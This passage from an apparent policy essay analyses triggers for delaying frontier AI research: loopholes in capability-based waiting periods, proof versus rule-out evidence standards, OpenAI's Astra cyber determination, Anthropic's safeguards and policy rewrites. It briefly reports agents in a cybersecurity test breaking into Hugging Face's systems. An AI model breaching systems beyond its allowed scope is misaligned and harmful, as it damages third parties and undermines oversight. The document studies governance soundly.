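Lifland calls the assumptions behind the 60-to-90-day estimates generous. Under them, the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, whereas Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities. If most improvements are too small to count, the real delay will be shorter. The estimates are also medians of very wide ranges. They agree fairly well with those of Gould and Bostock, but this is weak confirmation because both sets come from the AI Futures Project's modelling.

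Anthropic's postponement of pretraining appears to matter even less. Lifland's group estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so delaying one training run does little to slow overall progress.

### Five small updates

The word "significantly" could let a developer avoid the wait by splitting a large gain into small updates. Suppose the law defines a significant gain as more than 5 points on the Epoch index, and a developer's best model, which has already completed its wait, scores 160. If the developer's next model scored 170, a gain of nearly nine months' progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year, the developer would have to wait 60 days before using it for research. Instead, the developer finishes five updates two weeks apart, from 1 April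 to 27 May, each scoring 2 points more than the last. If the law compares each update with the one before, none of them has to wait.

Frequent small updates are a normal way to develop software, so a developer might make them without meaning to avoid the rule. The rule should therefore work whatever the developer's motive.

annawang would compare each new model with the last one that completed its wait. The first two updates, at 162 and 164, are within 5 points of 160, so the developer may use them at once. The third, at 166, has to wait, and so do the fourth and fifth. The rule needs two details to work. Updates that never had to wait must not count as having completed one, or the comparison would move up with each of them. And once an update has to wait, it should serve the full 60 days. Otherwise, when the third update completes its wait on 28 June, the developer could argue that the fifth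 is now only 4 points better than the comparison model and start using it after 32 days.

The law could instead add up the gains since the last wait. On a single index this gives the same answer, because 2 + 2 + 2 is also 6. Adding is useful when the developer can no longer run the old model on the current tests, but it is less accurate. If each measured gain has an independent error of 1 point, the total of five gains has an error of about 2.2 points. The developer must also add every measured gain, including those it judged "not significant". If it counted each 2-point gain as zero, the total would never rise above zero.

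An automatic start date would limit how long a developer could go without a wait. Suppose a developer must wait before using any update it finishes more than three months after its last wait ended. If that wait ended on 1 February, the developer could use the third update at once, but the fourth and fifth, from 13 and 27 May, would have to wait. This rule does not require measuring capability, but it also does not limit capability gains within the three months.

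The simplest rule is to delay every update, so that nobody has to decide what "significantly" means. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest letting companies use a model for AI research only some months, perhaps nine, after it finishes training.

| Rule | First update that must wait | Best score available for research on 1 June | Date the 170-point version becomes available |
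|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with the previous update | None | 170 | 27 May |
| Compare with the last model that served its wait | Third | 164 | 26 July |
| Add up gains since the last wait | Third | 164 | 26 July |
| Automatic start after three months | Fourth | 166 | 26 July |
| Every update waits 60 days | First | 162 | 26 July |

Making every update wait would also delay harmless repairs. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) mentions an alternative definition under which a company may use any model no more capable than those it had already trained a set number of months earlier. The company could then use a corrected version of an old model immediately, but somebody would again have to measure capability. annawang would let the auditor release one named checkpoint early in an emergency, for instance to counter a model that is already causing damage.

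Comparing each update with the last model that completed its waiting period seems best if a law keeps the word "significantly". This exempts minor repairs and limits how much a model can improve before the next wait. With a threshold of 5 points, that limit is about four months of progress at the recent pace, so a legislature that wanted a real delay would need a lower threshold. But a threshold of 1 or 2 points would be within the measurement error, so it would be simpler to make every update wait. annawang would also penalise developers that wrongly claimed a model was not covered, which would discourage them from resolving every doubtful measurement in their own favour.

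Anthropic's 30-day reporting rule already provides some protection against splitting. The company compares an internal model with all the models whose risks it has publicly analysed, not with last month's version, so five unpublished updates would count together. If Anthropic published an analysis of each update, the baseline would rise each time, but the public would at least have the analyses.

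### Phase-in dates and existing models

A new rule also needs its own start date. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but developers of models on the market before that day have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A developer that released a model on 1 August 2025 therefore got two more years to comply than one that released a model a day later.

Such a gap gives developers a reason to release a model just before the date. It may also tempt them to keep updating an exempt model under its old name instead of launching a new one. A policy could prevent this by exempting only the exact weights in use on a stated day, identified by a filed hash. Some grace for existing products is reasonable, because people may depend on them. There is less reason to exempt a model from a waiting period before research use, since customers don't lose a product when researchers have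 to keep using the previous model.

If a law compares each new model with the last one to complete its waiting period, it also has to name the first comparison model, because no model has completed a wait yet. Suppose a legislature passes the law on 1 March and it takes effect on 1 September. If the comparison model is the best one in research use on 1 September, a developer has six months to put a much stronger model into use without a wait. If it is the best one in research use on 1 March, a stronger model finished in August will have to complete its 60-day wait first. The earlier date is better, and the date legislators first publish the proposal might be better still.

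Fixed calendar dates avoid some of these problems. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that AI companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. A company can miss such a date but can't move it by delaying a model or a decision. Fixed dates suit one-time tasks, such as hiring an auditor. Duties that recur with each new model also need a start event, whose date the auditor could record.

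## What should happen while the evidence is unclear, and who may reset or rewrite the trigger?

A developer can spend months unsure whether it has crossed a threshold. Its policy could require it to act only once it has shown that it crossed the threshold (a proof standard), or to act unless it can rule that out (a rule-out standard). When measurements are poor, the two standards can require action on very different dates. A developer that dislikes the result may also be able to change the policy.

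### How sure should a developer be?

METR estimated in October 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.65 either way. If the threshold were 2 and Anthropic had to act only once the whole interval was above it, Anthropic would wait for an estimate of 2.65. If it had to act unless the whole interval was below 2, it would start at 1.35. If the estimate rose by 0.1 a month, the second rule would require action 13 months earlier.

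A developer can choose a point in between by comparing the harm from two mistakes. Let F be the harm from responding to a false alarm, M the harm from missing a real crossing, and p the probability of a crossing. Acting is worthwhile if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently, if p is greater than F / (F + M).

| Harm from missing a crossing, compared with a false alarm | Act when the chance of a crossing exceeds | Estimated pace at that point |
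|---|---|---|
| 39 times as great | 2.5% | 1.35 |
| 3 times as great | 25% | 1.8 |
| Equal | 50% | 2.0 |
| One 39th as great | 97.5% | 2.65 |

(The table assumes that errors follow a bell curve and that the developer had no view about the pace before measuring it.)

The proof standard in this example therefore suits only a developer that considers a false alarm about 39 times as harmful as a missed crossing. That ratio is hard to defend even for a halt. The rule-out standard is easier to justify for tighter security, which costs less than a halt and remains useful after a false alarm. On the same assumptions, METR's estimate of 1.9 implies a 38 per cent chance that the true pace was above 2, so a halt would be justified if missing a crossing was more than about 1.6 times as harmful as halting needlessly.

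In October 2024 Anthropic adopted a rule-out standard, which required it to make an affirmative case that its models were sufficiently far from its thresholds. In version 3.4, Anthropic treats the AI research threshold as met only "if we determine" that either of its two conditions holds. This is closer to a proof standard, although Anthropic needs to find only that automation is a plausible cause of an acceleration. If the evidence on the pace itself is inconclusive, the definition does not require Anthropic to act.

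If OpenAI's system for monitoring training runs flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive. A policy could apply a similar rule to a high reading of the pace of progress, though it would have to allow weeks for the investigation.

### Astra: 26 days from doubt to confirmation

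In August 2026 OpenAI applied the rule-out standard to Astra, then unreleased. The Critical threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. After a few days of tests and some expert assessments, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out this capability in Astra. It announced the decision the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

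| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 6 August | Concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability |
| 7 August | Announced stricter security and paused Astra work that did not yet meet it |
| 18 August | Reported that many Astra workloads were still paused and its largest planned training run was on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run it had held back |
| 1 September | Confirmed the Critical level and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
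| 3 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks because agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in the break-in.

If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, work on Astra could have continued under weaker security for another 26 days. Acting sooner delayed research, but OpenAI limited the delay by checking workloads one at a time and moving safety research to the new systems first.

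The later evidence was much stronger. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 100 per cent on a benchmark of known software flaws, but it might have seen some of them in training. OpenAI then tested it on flaws disclosed after its training data ended, and Astra also found two that were previously unknown. In tests that experts supervised without giving hints, Astra broke out of a browser after 29 hours. The experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they gave Astra the official release, and it broke out of that after another 12 hours. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

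OpenAI could still have argued that Astra fell short of the level. Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and a browser and an operating system are arguably not "many" critical systems. To its credit, OpenAI treated the level as reached despite this doubt. But it announced the finding together with its decision that the safeguards were good enough for release, so by then confirming the level had few consequences for it.

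OpenAI had been even more cautious about the lower, High threshold. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that in December 2025 the company was planning as though each new model could reach that level in cybersecurity. Planning this way means safeguards can be ready before the first worrying test result.

### ASL-3, Opus 4.6 and research on AI

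Anthropic also followed the rule-out standard when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. These include classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems, which make model weights harder to steal. Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but even a well-resourced randomised controlled trial did not show that it was high. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone" and expects companies to remain in it for a long time.

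He believes the policy made Anthropic's models harder to misuse, but he is unsure whether this was worth all the effort. Teams across the company had to build the classifiers into its products, deal with wrongly blocked customers and decide who could have an exemption. Acting on weak evidence imposed these burdens, though a halt would have imposed much larger ones. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the safeguards but sets no condition for lifting them, so a precaution has in effect become permanent.

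In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's earlier threshold for AI research. It admitted that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". The evidence in that month's Risk Report included the staff survey that METR found uninformative.

The standard of proof also affects how a company should read a survey. Suppose that 3 of 20 researchers believe a model could already do a junior colleague's job. Their answers would not show that the model had crossed the threshold, but if those three use the model most, the company could hardly claim to have ruled it out. It should publish the dissenting answers and say in advance how many would trigger a provisional response.

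As well as making its determination, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage for Opus 4.6. It had already promised one for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to identify the main risks from misaligned models and explain how it had reduced them. Publishing a report either way seems a good approach when the required response takes little effort, because the company then does much of what the threshold requires, however it answers the difficult question of whether the model has crossed it.

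Neither company seems to have found since then that it has crossed its threshold for AI research. In early November, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, which implies that it had not yet determined that it had. OpenAI stated in the system card for GPT-5.6, the model before Astra, that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached the High threshold for self-improvement. Astra then solved 78 per cent of a set of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, below the score OpenAI treats as indicating High capability.

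That score is weak evidence that Astra is below the High threshold. OpenAI defines High by how much a model helps its researchers, and its agents were already putting in about three times as many workdays as its staff. Many of those agents needed help, so OpenAI may be right that Astra is below High. But if OpenAI applied the same standard as in cybersecurity, it would have to explain why it can rule out High, and a debugging score just below an indicative threshold does not explain that.

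### Quick to start, slow to lift

A developer can limit the harm from uncertainty by imposing provisional safeguards at the first credible high reading and lifting them only after several low ones. The table uses the earlier assumptions that 10 per cent of monthly readings are high when the true pace is below the threshold and 80 per cent are high during a real breach.

| Low readings in a row needed to lift the safeguards | Share of time in force when the true pace is below the threshold | Share of time in force during a real breach | Average time until the developer wrongly lifts them |
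|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 80% | 5 months |
| 2 | 19% | 96% | 2.5 years |
| 3 | 27% | 99% | 13 years |
| 5 | 41% | over 99.9% | 325 years |

Requiring three low readings before lifting safeguards is reasonable when the safeguards are tighter security or outside access to the developer's data. Requiring five would add little protection during a breach and keep the safeguards in force unnecessarily much more often. Even with three, a developer that had never crossed the threshold would be under restrictions about a quarter of the time, which is far too often for a halt in training. The developer should therefore impose the less disruptive safeguards at once, but use the confirming reading recommended earlier before it stops training.

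The developer could also use a lower threshold for lifting the safeguards. If the true pace is exactly 2 and monthly readings have a standard error of 0.4, three readings in a row would fall below 2 after about 14 months on average, but three in a row would fall below 1.7 only after about nine years. If the true pace fell to 1.3, the lower threshold would delay lifting the safeguards by only about a month.

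Provisional safeguards also have to start quickly. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI's newer systems can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, and they stop work automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. OpenAI built these controls for security incidents, but they suggest that a temporary stop need not be delayed for weeks by technical difficulty.

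### Germany's emergency brake

In April 2021, Germany's parliament passed a federal "emergency brake" against Covid-19, section 28b of the Infection Protection Act, which used different day counts for starting and ending restrictions. The trigger was a district's number of new infections per 100,000 people over seven days, as published by the Robert Koch Institute, the national public health agency. If this number exceeded 100 on three consecutive days, restrictions such as a night-time curfew began two days later. They ended two days after the number had been below 100 on five consecutive working days, which in German law include Saturdays.

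Suppose a district was above 100 on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, so restrictions began on Friday. If the figure was below 100 every day from the following Monday, the fifth working day was Friday and the restrictions ended on Sunday. But if it rose to 101 that Wednesday, the count started again on Thursday. Sunday neither counted nor broke the run, so the fifth working day was the next Tuesday, and the restrictions lasted until Thursday. Under Nasdaq's dollar rule, by contrast, recovery takes fewer days than breach, since a company needs 30 bad days to be in breach but normally only ten good ones to recover.

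The law required local authorities to announce the dates and did not let them treat a district at 101 as a special case. In March, the federal and state governments had agreed on a similar brake that the states were to apply themselves. Several states did not apply it strictly, even though they had accepted the threshold only weeks before. Voluntary tripwires could fail in the same way.

The comparison with AI fails in an important way, because the danger from infections falls when infections do, but a model that can break into a hardened browser keeps that ability no matter how slowly the next model arrives. A tripwire based on ability should therefore end only when the safeguards are good enough or the finding turns out to be wrong. OpenAI used roughly this standard when it let work on Astra resume.

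A sustained run of low readings suits a rate trigger better, but a halt to training should itself reduce the measured pace, just as a curfew is meant to reduce infections. Low readings during a halt therefore show that the halt is working, but they are weak evidence of what will happen afterwards. A developer should lift a halt in stages, and return to the previous stage if a single reading goes back above the threshold.

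### Rewriting the rule near the threshold

Developers have good reasons to revise their policies. Karnofsky argues that a pause by one developer alone does little good, and that Anthropic's old policy was distorting the company's work every day. He says the policy's highest security goals were out of reach without a pause that might last years, so staff had to choose between desperate projects and ordinary improvements that would fall short. He wants people to judge each change on its merits, without presuming that any loosening is dishonourable.

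Outsiders have trouble judging a change on its merits when it comes just as a threshold begins to matter. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers its ASL-3 security had to withstand. It said the relevant threats did not depend much on the few employees who might be able to steal a model. Karnofsky thinks protecting against such employees would have been unrealistic in the time available. Both explanations may be true, but the change still made the standard easier to meet shortly before it took effect.

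The complete rewrite came two weeks after the Opus 4.6 determination. Karnofsky had been pushing for a rewrite for about a year, so the determination can hardly have prompted it. Still, Anthropic replaced a threshold that it had just described as increasingly hard to rule out.

OpenAI announced that it would revise its safety rules eleven days after saying it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI then applied the old threshold to Astra anyway, and the changes it has described so far are mostly stricter. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document a run's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. OpenAI is working on a framework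 to codify this, which would make a lack of evidence a reason to stop.

An earlier OpenAI revision is less reassuring. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised in the 2023 version that independent third parties would audit its evaluations, then ignored the promise. The 2025 version calls for outside review only when OpenAI considers that a deployment warrants it, which the critique describes as weaker but more honest. If a company can drop a promise after breaking it, outsiders have little reason to rely on its next one.

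### When competitors do not follow

OpenAI and Anthropic can both relax their duties because of what competitors do, but their defaults are opposite. OpenAI's safeguards apply unless a less careful rival gives it a reason to lower them. Anthropic's promise to delay applies only if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, or strong evidence that its rivals have good safeguards.

OpenAI therefore still has its duty when the evidence about competitors is uncertain, but Anthropic does not. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. OpenAI is openly trying to build an automated AI researcher, so Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that it is alone. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing voluntarily, but its promise to delay is unlikely to bind it in a close race.

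The critic of OpenAI's framework nevertheless sees a benefit in its competitor clause, because a company that may lawfully lower its safeguards has less reason to pretend that they are adequate. Karnofsky similarly expects Anthropic's new Risk Reports to be more honest because an unwelcome conclusion no longer leads to a ruinous pause. This is plausible, but if a company admits to a high risk and continues anyway, the public is informed of the risk and still exposed to it.

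A better competitor clause would keep the duty in place by default, as OpenAI's does, and require someone else to agree that a competitor's conduct justifies an exception. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction by requiring its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, not just its executives, to approve the Risk Report if its case for going ahead depends largely on risks that other developers already create. The exception should also expire, perhaps after three months, so that one careless release by a competitor does not excuse everyone permanently.

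### Notice, consent and a freeze

Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Trust. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it can announce and apply a change on the same day. Between 24 February and 8 July 2026, it issued five versions, about 34 days apart on average. It publishes a list of changes, which makes them easy to find afterwards but gives nobody time to object before they take effect.

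A developer could adopt a notice period, promising that any change that raises a threshold, lengthens a duration condition or weakens a response will take effect 90 days after publication, while stricter changes may apply at once. The drawback is that a bad rule would stay in force for another three months. At twice the baseline pace, six months' worth of ordinary progress would happen in that time.

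Companies and their critics will also disagree about which changes loosen a trigger. Anthropic presented several of its 2026 revisions as clarifications. In the 8 July version, it made clear that AI help that only kept progress from slowing down would not count as a dramatic acceleration. The simplest answer is to apply both versions during the notice period and follow whichever requires the stronger response. With 90 days' notice, Anthropic would have had to judge its August Risk Report by the previous wording as well, at a time when its private estimate was slightly below two.

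A 90-day notice period alone would not stop a developer from loosening the rule before an expected crossing. If the reading is 1.6 and rising by 0.1 a month, the developer has four months before it reaches the threshold of 2, which is enough time to publish a looser rule and wait 90 days. The developer should therefore also freeze loosening changes, including those already announced, whenever a reading is within 0.3 of the threshold. In this example, the freeze would begin after a month, at 1.7, and last until three readings in a row were below 1.7.

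Karnofsky's reasoning supports a freeze on last-minute policy changes, although he does not propose one. He opposed keeping the old policy until the last moment because dropping it then would teach other companies that they can scrap such commitments as soon as they become inconvenient. If last-minute changes do that much damage, a developer loses little by giving them up, provided it can still revise its policy well before the threshold.

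It would need an exception for real mistakes, such as a broken benchmark. The developer should then need consent from someone who does not report to its executives. The Trust is one candidate, since it can already order outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers. Embedded evaluators would know the evidence better, but a developer that chooses its evaluators might choose lenient ones. Whoever decides should have a short deadline, perhaps two weeks, and the old rule should stay in force if they do not answer.
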